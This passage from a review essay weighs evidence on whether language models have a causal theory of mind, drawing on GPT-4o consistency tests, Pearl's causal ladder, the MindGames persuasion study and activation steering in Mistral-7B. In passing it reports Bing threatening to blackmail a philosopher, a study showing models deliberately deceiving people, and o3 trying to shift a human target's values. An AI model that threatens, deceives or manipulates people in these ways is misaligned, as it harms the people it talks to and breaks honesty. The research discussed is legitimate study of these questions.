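| Both together | 55.56% | 88.89% |

The researchers argue that scores on such a lenient check should be near 100%, and that GPT-4o's scores, together with its results on the stricter check, show that its predictions and inferences are "unrelated". The first point is fair, because anyone who worked backwards correctly from a single forward model would pass every time, as long as some mental state could produce the action. But scores below 100% support a much weaker conclusion, that the predictions and inferences are imperfectly related.

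A system that ignored the action and always inferred the same mental states from the same story would pass about half the time, because those mental states lead to only one of the two actions and each story appears once with each action. The comparison with GPT-4o is clearest for the joint inferences, because there are only 18 of them (nine combinations of contents, each with two actions). The system would pass nine, while GPT-4o passed 10 in ContainerWorld and 16 in MovieWorld.

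So "unrelated" fairly describes GPT-4o's joint inferences about fruit in ContainerWorld and comes close to describing its inferences about desires there. It is probably wrong for beliefs in ContainerWorld, and it is wrong for MovieWorld, where Muchovej and colleagues called the agreement "striking" before reaching the same conclusion. The belief scores also show that GPT-4o didn't always assume that Jason's and Alex's beliefs matched the facts, although it may have done so some of the time.

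GPT-4o was more consistent about films, which seems strange because it agreed less with the full program there. Part of the reason may be that it seldom predicted that Jason would go to the basket. Only a few mental states would have led it to that prediction, so when Jason does go to the basket, an inference about his mental state can easily miss them all. GPT-4o predicted the later film more than half the time, so many more mental states would have led it to predict that film.

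The example prompts for joint inferences also raise doubt, because they leave out the action and allow "apples" or "oranges" as beliefs about a container but not both. The missing action is presumably a mistake in the figure, since GPT-4o could hardly have passed 16 of 18 without knowing it. If the missing option for both fruits isn't a mistake in the figure too, GPT-4o had no way to report one of the three beliefs that Jason could have.

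### The missing human comparison

The researchers use their full program in place of people in the first study, and report no human answers to the questions in the second and third. Nobody knows how well a person's predictions about Jason would match the same person's predictions about Alex, or how often people's inferences would pass the validity check. The researchers argue that a theory of mind need not be human, which justifies not grading GPT-4o against human answers. But people are the one case where theory-theorists are confident that there is a theory. If people also scored well below the ceiling, a score below it couldn't show that a system lacks a theory.

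In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) showed people a player moving through a maze of locked doors and asked how likely the player was to be heading for each of four gems. When the researchers split the participants into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at between .73 and .80, depending on the version of the game. Some of the shortfall from perfect agreement is noise from small groups, which doesn't affect a model's probabilities in the same way. Even so, "at or near ceiling" looks like a high bar for judgements of this sort.

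GPT-4o also had to answer immediately in a fixed format, with no room to reason. Inferring a mental state from an action means considering several possible states, predicting what each would lead to and comparing the results. A system could have a good forward model and still be unable to do all that in a single step.

Ying and colleagues show how hard the backward step can be. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model, turn each situation into code that set out what the person might believe or want and what each action would do. Their program, which assumes that people act roughly rationally, then worked backwards from the person's actions. Its inferences about beliefs, desires, rewards and costs had correlations of .75 to .87 with people's inferences. When Gemini had to draw the inferences itself from the same code, the correlations fell to between −.08 and .20. Gemini already had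 the particulars of each situation, so it lacked either the principle of rational action or the ability to work backwards from that principle. Either could also explain GPT-4o's failures in the third study.

### Newer models

The results come from one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o that the researchers tested in November 2024. The abstract of *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, in the 2025 proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society, draws a conclusion only about GPT-4o. The longer 2026 version extends that conclusion to language models in general, though it lists the use of a single model as a limitation.

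Nobody seems to have published a detailed reply or a replication with a newer model. One obstacle to replication is that the method needs the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, which some companies don't release. Muchovej and colleagues could not test Claude 3.5 for this reason. The probability of the final word also means less for a model that reasons before answering, because the reasoning may already have determined that word. Asking each question many times and counting the answers would avoid both problems, but it would be more expensive.

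Related work suggests that GPT-4o is a poor guide to later models. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) argues that training models to think before they answer makes them less fragile on theory of mind tests.

Ying and colleagues come closest to testing the kind of inference at issue in the third study. In one task, a student walks around a campus looking for a food truck, and the observer infers from the route what the student believes and wants. In the other, an astronaut crosses different terrains to collect packages, and the observer infers how much the astronaut values each package and how much effort each terrain takes to cross. The table shows how well the models' judgements correlated with people's.

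| Inference | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Student's beliefs | −.03 | .52 |
| Student's desires | .15 | .45 |
| Value of packages | −.20 | .33 |
| Cost of terrain | −.17 | .80 |

GPT-4o's answers were almost unrelated to people's, while those of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, were substantially related to them. This study isn't a replication, because the models had to read the routes from pictures, and GPT-4o made many factual errors in reading them. It also compared the models' answers with people's answers rather than with the models' own predictions, so it doesn't measure consistency.

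In the maze game, o3 matched people about as well as people matched one another in four of the five versions. It did worse (.52) in the version where keys are reusable, so that one key can open more than one door. In one maze, the player goes for a particular key, and under the usual rules people think this makes one gem the most likely goal. Once they learn that keys are reusable, they judge a second gem about equally likely, because the same key would open both doors on the way to it. o3 instead rated the two gems about equally likely under the usual rules and favoured the first once keys were reusable. Abstraction requires keeping the principles of a theory fixed while the circumstances change, and o3 failed to do that here.

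The Yale researchers expected other language models to do no better than GPT-4o, reasoning that such models struggle to recover causal models from statistical regularities. The results for o3 make that prediction less safe than it was in 2024, but they don't settle whether the reasoning behind it is sound.

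## Whether a system trained on text can hold a causal theory

The Yale researchers' doubt about GPT-4o has a more general form. If nobody can learn what causes what from statistical regularities alone, then no amount of text will give a language model a theory of how mental states cause behaviour. Tiehen (2026) argues in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* that language models have no theory of mind, because a theory of mind is a causal theory and language models cannot learn or understand causal relations.

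Tiehen also argues that language models can't assert anything. On the account Tiehen adapts from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, someone who asserts that it is raining intends to cause a belief in the listener by getting the listener to recognise that intention. A system with no concept of belief can't intend this, so Tiehen's second conclusion depends on the first.

### Prayer, drought and rain

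The premise about causes comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist whose methods for causal inference have also shaped philosophy and psychology. Pearl arranges questions on a ladder with three rungs. The lowest rung is association, where we ask how likely y is when we observe x, written P(y | x). The second is intervention, where we ask how likely y would be if we made x happen, written P(y | do(x)). The third is counterfactuals, where we know what happened and ask what would have happened if x had been different.

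Tiehen's example uses church records from Murcia, Spain, from 1600 to 1836. The economist José-Antonio Espín-Sánchez and colleagues found that rain was 71% more likely on any given day if the town's church had held prayers for rain within the past month. They think this is because people pray during droughts, and the weather conditions behind a drought in that region also tend to bring rain later. Seeing the church pray is therefore a good reason to expect rain, but praying would not help someone who wants tomorrow's softball game rained off.

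Some invented figures make the difference exact. Suppose that half of all months are drought months, and that the church prays in 80% of those and 20% of the others. Rain follows 30% of drought months and 10% of the others, whether or not anyone prays. Then

P(rain | prayer) = (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.26,

P(rain | do(prayer)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20.

A record of only prayers and rain would fit just as well if prayer caused rain. Making the church pray would then raise the chance of rain to 26%. Adding droughts to the record helps, because rain is equally likely with or without prayer in drought months, and the same is true in other months. But the fuller record would still fit if prayer caused droughts and droughts caused rain. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved more generally that complete knowledge of associations almost never settles every question about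 interventions.

Pearl concludes that a learner needs some causal assumptions that it didn't get from its data. Tiehen says that standard deep learning models, including language models, start with none. Pearl thinks programmers could supply these assumptions, so he doesn't rule out causal reasoning by computers. Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's view is controversial and mainly works out what would follow if it were true.

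### Hidden states and visible words

Tiehen assumes theory-theory, the view that a theory of mind is a causal theory, and sets simulation theory aside. A learner could get the meaning of "pain" from a Ramsey sentence, but only if she already understood "causes", which the sentence does not define. Tiehen accepts that, by the same reasoning, language models would not understand everyday physics, such as why a badly stacked tower of blocks falls over.

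Tiehen then needs another explanation for why language models do well on false-belief tasks, and offers the word-association account. An onlooker has to infer Maxi's belief because it is hidden, but words for mental states appear in the text itself. In "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the word "pain" is as easy to see as the word "crying". A language model can learn which words for mental states go with which words for behaviour and circumstances, and use those statistics to continue a new text. When the text is a false-belief story that ends with a question, the continuation is the answer. The model never has to infer a hidden cause. Tiehen suggests that children wouldn't need a theory either if they could see other people's pains as plainly as words on a page.

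This explains some results well, especially the way the word "thinks" pushed certain models towards one answer whatever the character had seen. It is less convincing as a full explanation, because writers often leave out words for mental states. A novelist may write only that a woman patted her pockets and turned back, and a reader who works out why has a better chance of guessing the next sentence. The SimpleToM story about mouldy crisps doesn't mention what Mary knows, yet most of the models correctly answered that she was unaware of the mould.

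A network trained only to predict what comes next in a sequence can also learn to represent things the sequence never shows, when doing so helps it predict. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. According to *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), the network came to represent the state of the board internally, and when researchers altered that representation, its predictions changed to match the altered board. This does not show that a language model represents beliefs, which are much messier than an Othello board.

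### Experiments that a model reads about

Pearl's limit applies to learners whose data consist of passive observations, but text also contains reports of interventions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that the experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper. Accounts of somebody debugging a program also describe interventions and their results.

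A chronicle might report that a bishop in Murcia drew lots to decide when the church would pray, and that rain came equally often either way. A language model receives this as words that occur together, but the words give the answer to a question on Pearl's second rung, whether making the church pray brings rain. A learner limited to associations between words can therefore still receive information about interventions in the world. Stories about people are full of such information, because characters tell each other things, hide things and lie, and the story describes what the others do as a result. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) makes a similar point about scientific prose, arguing that its regularities track real causes because the people who write it understand those causes.

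Pearl seems to have partly changed his view. Tiehen cites a 2023 Amstat News interview, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, as extending the limit to language models, but a forum post about the same interview, *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, describes it as a partial retraction. According to a summary of a later conversation, *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl*, Pearl accepts that language models can learn from the causal models embedded in what people write. He denies that this amounts to learning causality from data alone, and he calls their output a "salad of rumors".

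That is a much weaker claim than the one Tiehen needs. Pearl's limit concerns what a learner can discover unaided, whereas Tiehen's conclusion follows only if a language model can't have causal knowledge at all, even second-hand, the way most people know that smoking causes cancer.

Tiehen could answer that only readers who already understand causation can gain second-hand knowledge of it. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) similarly describes a model's causal talk as mimicry learned from human stories about causes. A system could learn that "smoking", "causes" and "cancer" go together and be unable to do anything else with the information. But another system might use what it had read to work out the results of interventions that no text describes, and "mimicry" would not describe that well. So the answer depends on what a model can do with causal claims, and we can't learn that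 from the definition of the ladder.

Two papers try to settle the question from the way language models learn, and they reach opposite conclusions. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) argues that a model which predicts each word from the words before it follows the order of the text, not the order of causes. This is true but proves little, because the rules of probability let us break any joint distribution into steps in any order without losing information.

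Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, compares training to experimenting. A model meets the same phrases in an enormous range of contexts and learns which changes in the context alter what comes next, much as an experimenter varies one condition at a time. The comparison is looser than Pietsch suggests. Nobody holds the rest of the text fixed during training, and a change can alter the next word without altering the events described. For example, the word "thinks" had a large effect on where some models expected David to look for his wine, but David's behaviour doesn't depend on which verb a narrator chooses.

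### Learning from an expert's experiments

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a passive learner, which takes no actions of its own during training, can go beyond the causal links in its data. They trained a network to imitate an expert's recorded actions on a system of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed from game to game. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then chose the setting that would raise a target variable the most.

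D never affected E in the training games, even indirectly, but it did in the test games. In the hardest test games, changing D was the best way to raise E. The network ran its own experiments, used the new link between D and E, and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than any of four simpler ones, two of which relied on correlations alone.

The researchers then gave a related problem in words to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. Objects differed in colour, shape and texture. Only one of these dimensions counted in each game, and picking the odd one out on that dimension earned a reward. The model could alter objects to find out which dimension counted. Its prompt contained four worked games in which the answer was always one of two dimensions, and it then had to play a game in which the answer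 was the third. Chinchilla succeeded only when the worked games included explanations and reasoning.

These results undermine the claim that language models can only recite causal links they have read about, but they are far from showing that a model has a causal theory of minds. The causal systems in the experiments were tiny and included no people, and the researchers selected Chinchilla's worked games by how much they improved its play on the two familiar dimensions. The networks learned to find causes by intervening, which is different from already knowing how beliefs lead to actions. Lampinen and colleagues also expect learners that act for themselves to develop more robust strategies.

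### A theorem about robust agents

Richens and Everitt come at the problem from the other end and ask what a system must have learned if it performs well enough. Their agent sees part of a situation, makes a decision and receives a score, the utility U. Its regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible policy:

δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy],

where E means the average. Someone then intervenes on the situation, and the agent, which knows about the change, must decide again without retraining. Richens and Everitt prove that if regret stays low after every change in a large class, an observer could reconstruct an approximate causal model of the situation from the agent's decisions. For small δ, the error in that model grows in proportion to δ, and it vanishes when the decisions are perfect.

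Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. She has no time to learn by trial and error. If she still judges the patients' risks well, she must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

The same reasoning applies to Noor, the barista whose coworker swaps the milk. Someone might tell her about the swap, the customer might change the order, or she might forget which milk the customer wanted. A system that predicted her actions well after every such change or combination of changes would have to contain information about how seeing, believing and wanting lead to action. If word associations produced those predictions, they would have to include this causal knowledge, so they would not be an alternative to it.

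No language model in the experiments so far comes near that level. GPT-3.5 gave wrong answers when the bag of popcorn became transparent, and GPT-5 often mispredicted what Mary would do about her crisps. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a causal model. Richens and Everitt note, as Pearl did, that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined.

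The theorem also concerns only the information in an agent's decisions. A table listing the right decision for every possible change would satisfy it. On the Evans–Davies account, however, the table would hold no theory, because no single state would explain many of its entries.

The proof also covers only decisions that don't affect the situation they are about, such as predicting what a story character will do, so it doesn't cover persuading someone. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that act on their surroundings to reach many different goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends that result to agents that see only part of their surroundings and act partly at random. The model these agents must have is a predictive model of their environment.

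### The prediction about changing minds

Tiehen also proposes a test based on how people use their understanding of minds in nearly all their dealings with each other. A language model with such an understanding should use it too, by making threats, pleading, asking unprompted questions or offering information in exchange for something. Unlike stacking blocks, which requires arms, these ways of influencing people require only words.

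Tiehen sees little sign of this. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, for example, threatened to blackmail the philosopher Seth Lazar in February 2023 but never followed up. Tiehen does grant the relevance of a 2024 study by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues that appears to show models deliberately deceiving people.

The prediction assumes that a language model has goals it could advance by influencing people. Tiehen takes no position on whether language models have intentions. A system with no goals of its own, or one whose training had discouraged manipulation, could understand minds very well and never use that understanding to influence anyone. A fairer test would give the model a goal that it can reach only by changing someone's mind.

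### Persuading a rational bot

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, designed a game called MindGames to do this. A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, for example about AI policy. Each proposal affects three things, such as safety, the speed of development and public trust, and each player likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of the three. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five.

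Suppose the persuader wants proposal A and the target currently prefers C. Two of the missing facts, one in favour of A and one against C, would lead the target to choose A. If the target learned all four, it would choose B. The persuader therefore has to disclose some facts and withhold others, and the game doesn't allow lying.

The target is a program that always picks the proposal that best suits its values, given the information it has. It answers questions about its information and values truthfully but volunteers nothing. The persuader can see both in the "revealed" condition but has to ask about them in the "hidden" condition.

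Guessing seldom works. Two of the nine facts are necessary, two spoil the result and five don't matter. A persuader who discloses n facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both spoilers, and the bracket is the chance that both necessary facts then come up. The probability peaks at about 7.5% when n is 6.

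The 124 human persuaders won 29% of the hidden games and 22% of the revealed ones. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview won 78% of the revealed games, but in the hidden games its win rate was 11 points below the human rate and not reliably above the 10% chance baseline. DeepSeek-R1 did much the same. GPT-4o and two Llama models did poorly in both conditions. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with OpenAI's newer o3, which won 65% of the revealed games and 6% of the hidden ones.

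The models often disclosed too much before finding out what the target wanted. In its first message, o1-preview disclosed an average of 2.3 facts, while people disclosed 0.5. Over a full hidden game, o3 asked about the target's knowledge or values 4.7 times and disclosed 5.3 facts, while people asked 6.1 times and disclosed 2.5.

### Causal and associative theory of mind

Moore and colleagues interpret the gap by distinguishing a causal theory of mind from an associative one. A persuader with a causal theory of mind understands mental states as causes of behaviour. A persuader with an associative theory of mind has learned only which signs of a mental state go with which behaviour, for example that people look for things where they last saw them. The two theories often give the same predictions, but they differ when someone wants to change another person's mind.

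People who know a lot about a proposal may tend to support it because supporters read up on it. That association helps in guessing who supports the proposal, but it doesn't follow that telling an opponent more about it will win her over. A persuader needs to know what a person would choose if somebody changed her beliefs, which is a question about an intervention.

Moore and colleagues argue that humans have both causal and associative theories, and that o3 may have only an associative one. They reason that anyone who knows that choices depend on beliefs and values will try to find out what the target believes and values before disclosing anything. In the revealed condition, o3 could win by using the rule of thumb that targets favour whatever best satisfies their preferences, and matching facts to those preferences.

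But that rule of thumb is very close to the central principle of folk psychology, that people choose what they believe will get them what they want. To win a revealed game, the persuader also has to work out what the target would choose after hearing different sets of facts. This looks like the forward model, and o3 was much better at it than people. But when the target decides by adding up likes and dislikes, working out its choice could also be little more than arithmetic.

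Variations on the hidden condition suggest that o1-preview struggled mainly with deciding to ask. It won 60% of games when the prompt included an example of a successful game, and 80% when each turn offered an explicit choice between asking and disclosing. The second figure is about the same as when it could see the target's mind. There were only 20 games of each kind, but the result resembles the effect of reminders on SimpleToM, where models could use information about awareness once prompted to consider it. The models without reasoning training also asked more questions in these versions but won no more often, so asking was not their only obstacle.

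The human scores are also hard to interpret, because people with a causal theory of mind should find the game easier when they can see what the target knows and wants, and the participants didn't. Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants had trouble with the instructions. They also acknowledge that o3's failure in the hidden condition could reflect weak planning over several steps, limits on working memory or an unusually uncooperative partner. That failure is the best support for Tiehen in these studies, but it doesn't show that o3 failed because it lacks a causal theory.

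### Persuading people

In two further experiments, Moore and colleagues replaced the bot with human targets. In the first, the targets played a role with assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing well by those values. In the second, they acted on their own opinions, which the researchers estimated from a survey.

| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | People | 29% | 22% |
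| Rational bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People playing a role | People | 34% | 35% |
| People playing a role | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own opinions | People | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own opinions | o3 | 43% | 94% |

The model's leads in the hidden condition could be due to chance, and the 94% comes from only 18 games. The researchers had to discard more than half of the games, mostly because targets first chose a proposal that didn't fit their values. Even so, o3 clearly persuaded people in a condition where it had failed against the bot, and in the role-playing games it did so while asking about their knowledge or values only 0.4 times per game.

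Human targets were easier to persuade for several reasons. They volunteered information, so the persuader had less need to ask. When two proposals seemed equally good, the bot stuck with its first choice, but a person might go along with the persuader. People could also change what they cared about, and in one conversation o3 seemed to try to bring this about by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

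To see how much persuaders' success depended on choosing the right facts, the researchers calculated how the bot would have responded to the information disclosed in each role-playing game. In the hidden condition, it would have agreed in 2% of o3's games and 2% of the human persuaders' games. So people, like o3, mostly succeeded without the careful planning needed to persuade the bot, although some had managed it when they played against the bot.

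o3's success with people doesn't support Tiehen's conclusion. If persuading someone without planning around their beliefs showed that the persuader had no theory of mind, most of the human persuaders would have none either. The experiments show that persuasion often doesn't require a theory of mind. A model can influence people by saying a great deal, drawing on familiar arguments and relying on their cooperation. This is a problem for Tiehen's test, on which regular lies and threats in pursuit of a goal would be far more compelling evidence than scores on false-belief tasks. Influence would be evidence of a theory of mind only if the model adapted what it said to a particular listener's beliefs and desires.

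### Giving characters beliefs by moving things

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) removed rhetoric by reversing the Maxi task. The model receives a goal such as "Liam believes Ava is in the break room, and she is somewhere else" and has to bring it about by sending characters in and out of rooms, moving objects or changing them. The characters do as they are told and believe what they have witnessed. Some goals involve one character's belief about another's belief, and some combine up to three requirements.

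The researchers wrote 120 goals and set each in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception, for a total of 600 tasks. They gave these to six models, and 40 people attempted 15 tasks each. For every task they also wrote an ordinary version, with a finished story and questions about who believes what. The table gives the models' success rates, calculated from the study's counts, on the 440 tasks that could involve false beliefs.

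| Model | Produced the beliefs | Answered every question correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 7% |

GPT-5 was the only model to outperform people. These tasks require planning how to change what somebody believes, so GPT-5's score counts against the general claim that language models can describe beliefs but can't work out how to produce them in someone. The three models in the middle fit that claim better, since they answered questions well but acted on the same knowledge much less reliably.

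GPT-5 seldom failed at the same tasks in both versions. It produced the right beliefs in 82% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly, and in 73% of those whose questions it had answered incorrectly. We might expect a stronger connection if one theory lay behind both abilities. The weak connection could be due to either careless slips or two separate ways of handling beliefs.

Slater and colleagues also report that the models' scores varied more from place to place than people's did, and suggest that the models may rely more on linguistic associations. The evidence for this is weak for GPT-5, whose success rate varied by about five percentage points across the five places. With 120 tasks in each place, chance alone could produce a spread of nearly four points.

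The tasks cover only part of folk psychology. The characters have no desires and never choose an action, and the model doesn't have to question anyone, so success on them is compatible with o3's failure in the hidden games. Simple rules also determine what the characters believe from what they see. GPT-5 may have learned from stories that people who leave a room end up mistaken about what happened there, and sent characters out accordingly. Slater and colleagues accept that such a shortcut could explain their results. Whether GPT-5 used this shortcut or a causal model of belief depends on its internal workings, which the study didn't examine.

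## Belief representations in Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B

Researchers can only study the activations of models they can download, which rules out GPT-5. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used two much smaller models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-7B-Chat, and the BigToM stories about characters like Noor the barista. Mistral answered 95% of the belief questions correctly when the character had noticed the change, but only 33% when she had missed it. Its answers gave little sign that it distinguished a character's belief from the facts, so Zhu and colleagues looked for the distinction in its activations.

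### A probe on every attention head

Mistral has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words. Zhu and colleagues gave the model a story followed by a statement, with no question, and recorded the numbers each head produced at the last token. Each statement has one label for whether the character believes it and another for whether it is true.

| Noor | Statement about the pitcher | True for Noor | True in fact |
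|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the swap | It contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Saw the swap | It contains oat milk | No | No |
| Missed the swap | It contains almond milk | No | Yes |
| Missed the swap | It contains oat milk | Yes | No |

For each head and each label, they trained a logistic probe, which computes

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the head's list of numbers and w is a list of weights of the same length. The probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, adds a constant b, and uses σ to turn the total into a probability that the label is "yes". Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels. The weights also define a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far x lies along it.

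Many heads outside the earliest layers encode the facts, and a probe on the best one distinguished true statements from false ones 98% of the time. Far fewer heads encode the character's belief. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting it, but those on a small group in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. When Zhu and colleagues averaged over 100 random splits of the stories, the best head scored 78%.

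That figure means more than it might seem to. Suppose a head recorded only two separate things, whether Noor saw the swap and whether the statement is true in fact. The statement is true for Noor when both answers are "yes" or both are "no". A logistic probe would add a fixed amount for each "yes", so

score(yes, yes) + score(no, no) = score(yes, no) + score(no, yes).

The two scores on the left therefore can't both be above the cut-off if the two on the right are both below it. So the probe can get at most three of the four cases right, or 75%. Zhu and colleagues used 75% as the baseline in their statistical test, and the ten best heads all scored above it.

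They beat it by only a few points, but the best head did almost as well on false-belief stories (76%) as on true-belief ones (81%). A probe that got exactly three of the four cases right would score 100% on one kind of story and 50% on the other. So these heads probably carry information about the combination of what happened and what Noor saw. Probes with an extra layer did better still, but they are weaker evidence because they can compute the combination themselves from separate records of the two facts.

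The combination could also consist of words. In BigToM, the true statement always matches the later event, so a head that responded to "does not see" together with a mention of the earlier milk would be enough for the probe to succeed.

### Steering the heads

To find out whether the models use this information, Zhu and colleagues also changed the activations. They first trained a probe to sort statements into all four combinations of the two labels at once, which gives each combination its own direction. The best heads reached 79%, compared with 25% for guessing. They then took the direction for "true for the character, false in fact" and pushed the heads along it while the model wrote its answer:

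x′ = x + α s θ.

Here θ is the direction, s is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α sets the steering strength. They steered the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and chose α by trying a range of values.

The table gives scores on BigToM's belief questions. "Both" is the share of stories for which the model answered correctly both when the character noticed the change and when she missed it.

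| Direction of the push | Mistral: true belief | False belief | Both | DeepSeek: true belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| Towards "true for the character" | 96% | 30% | 29% | 73% | 50% | 42% |
| Away from "true in fact" | 84% | 49% | 41% | 65% | 46% | 44% |
| Towards "true for the character, false in fact" | 85% | 66% | 58% | 63% | 74% | 38% |

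Steering along the combined direction doubled Mistral's false-belief score, while random directions had almost no effect. Its true-belief score fell by ten points, partly because steering made the model give more answers the grading program couldn't recognise. Mistral still improved considerably overall, getting both versions right for 58% of the stories.

DeepSeek's result is weaker than its false-belief score suggests. Steering raised that score by 27 points, but the share of stories with both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. The share in which DeepSeek got only the false-belief version right rose from 10% to 36%. Steering mostly made DeepSeek favour the factually false option, whatever the character had seen.

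The third row is hard to reconcile with the idea that the middle heads hold a belief that Mistral uses. If they did, pushing towards "true for the character" should have helped, and it didn't. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a much stronger signal about the facts overrode the belief signal. That fits the improvement when they pushed against the factual signal alone, and the behavioural evidence that models often answer from the real state of the world. But it means that a good part of the effect came from weakening the factual signal, and less from strengthening the belief.

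Some of Mistral's original errors were in the answer letter rather than the belief. Zhu and colleagues list the 33 false-belief stories, out of 100, in which steering corrected the answer. In three of the first nine, Mistral had written the right belief before steering but put the wrong letter in front of it. For example, when asked about Juan, who hasn't noticed that his tomatoes are crushed, it gave the letter for "crushed" and then wrote that Juan believes they are ripe.

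### From belief questions to other questions

For a theory of mind, it matters more whether the same internal state is also used for other inferences. Zhu and colleagues took the direction they found with belief questions and applied it to questions about what the character will do, and to backward questions, which ask the model to infer a belief from an action.

| Model and question | True belief | False belief | Both |
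|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, action | 92% → 90% | 30% → 40% | 26% → 33% |
| Mistral, backward | 91% → 73% | 22% → 38% | 16% → 22% |
| DeepSeek, action | 77% → 75% | 48% → 57% | 31% → 37% |
| DeepSeek, backward | 64% → 57% | 50% → 57% | 29% → 28% |

The action results are more encouraging. Both models improved on false beliefs and lost only two points on true ones. The borrowed direction also worked about as well as one found using action questions, which raised Mistral's false-belief score to 41%. This would be surprising if belief and action questions relied on unrelated mechanisms. The heads that did well on one question type also tended to do well on the others, and the directions were similar. Still, even after a ten-point gain, Mistral was wrong about most of the actions of characters with false beliefs.

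On backward questions, the gain on false beliefs was no larger than the loss on true ones. Mistral's average over the two kinds of story fell from 56.5% to 55.5%, and DeepSeek's stayed at 57%. The direction clearly changed which answers the models preferred, but it did not make them better at inferring beliefs from actions, so its effect is poor evidence that it takes part in running the forward model in reverse.

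The transfer is across question types within BigToM's single story template. It supports the view that a single state underlies several inferences about Noor's milk and Ravi's mangoes, which is part of what tacit knowledge of a theory requires. It doesn't show whether the models use the same state when a character reads a wrong label or hears a lie.

Zhu and colleagues also traced which words in a story most affect the activations along these directions. These words described what the character wanted and did at first, the event, and whether she perceived it. Those are the right details for working out her belief, but they also make up most of the story in a template this regular.

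### Stories outside BigToM

The paper's appendix includes a test on ToMi, an older set of short, program-generated stories. In one, Evelyn leaves a cellar, Owen moves a belt from the bathtub to an envelope, and the model is asked where Evelyn will look for the belt. Zhu and colleagues steered Mistral with the same heads and direction they had used for BigToM's belief questions. Mistral's score on false-belief questions rose from 63.8% to 71.0%, while a random direction left it at 63.3%. Its score across all questions rose by only two points, to 67.9%.

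This transfer is impressive in that a direction found using belief questions about one set of stories improved predictions of action in another set with very different wording. Heads that were accurate on BigToM also tended to be accurate on ToMi (a correlation of .86), though their directions matched less closely than they did across BigToM's question types. But the plots are similar. ToMi is the Maxi task in a plainer style, and BigToM's characters also miss a change to something they had seen or prepared. The result is therefore better evidence that the direction generalizes to new wording than that it generalizes to a new type of situation.

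Steering barely changed Mistral's scores on unrelated tests. On MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions, it scored 57.5% without steering and 57.7% with it. The direction therefore probably doesn't just improve Mistral's answers in general.

### Size, tuning and wording

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) repeated the probing on twelve Llama 2 and Pythia models with 70 million to 70 billion weights. They probed the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, instead of individual heads.

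Every model encoded the facts well, including the smallest Pythia, whose probe was 95% accurate. That model is too small to understand much, so the label "true in fact" is probably easy to predict by matching the statement to the latest event. This makes it hard to accept Zhu and colleagues' description of the same label as the model's own belief. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied a stricter standard to models' own beliefs, which also requires that the representations affect behaviour, cohere with one another and work across subjects. They found only moderate coherence even in large models.

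The character's belief was harder to read, and only the middle and later layers encoded it well. The best probe reached around 80% accuracy for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and around 60% for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. Bortoletto and colleagues think the gap comes from training data, since Llama 2 learned from nearly seven times as much text. Further training to follow instructions and hold conversations raised accuracy by up to 29 points in the 7-billion Llama 2 but barely changed it in the 70-billion version. Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-7B-Chat both had such training, so Zhu and colleagues' results may be weak evidence of what small models learn from predicting text alone.

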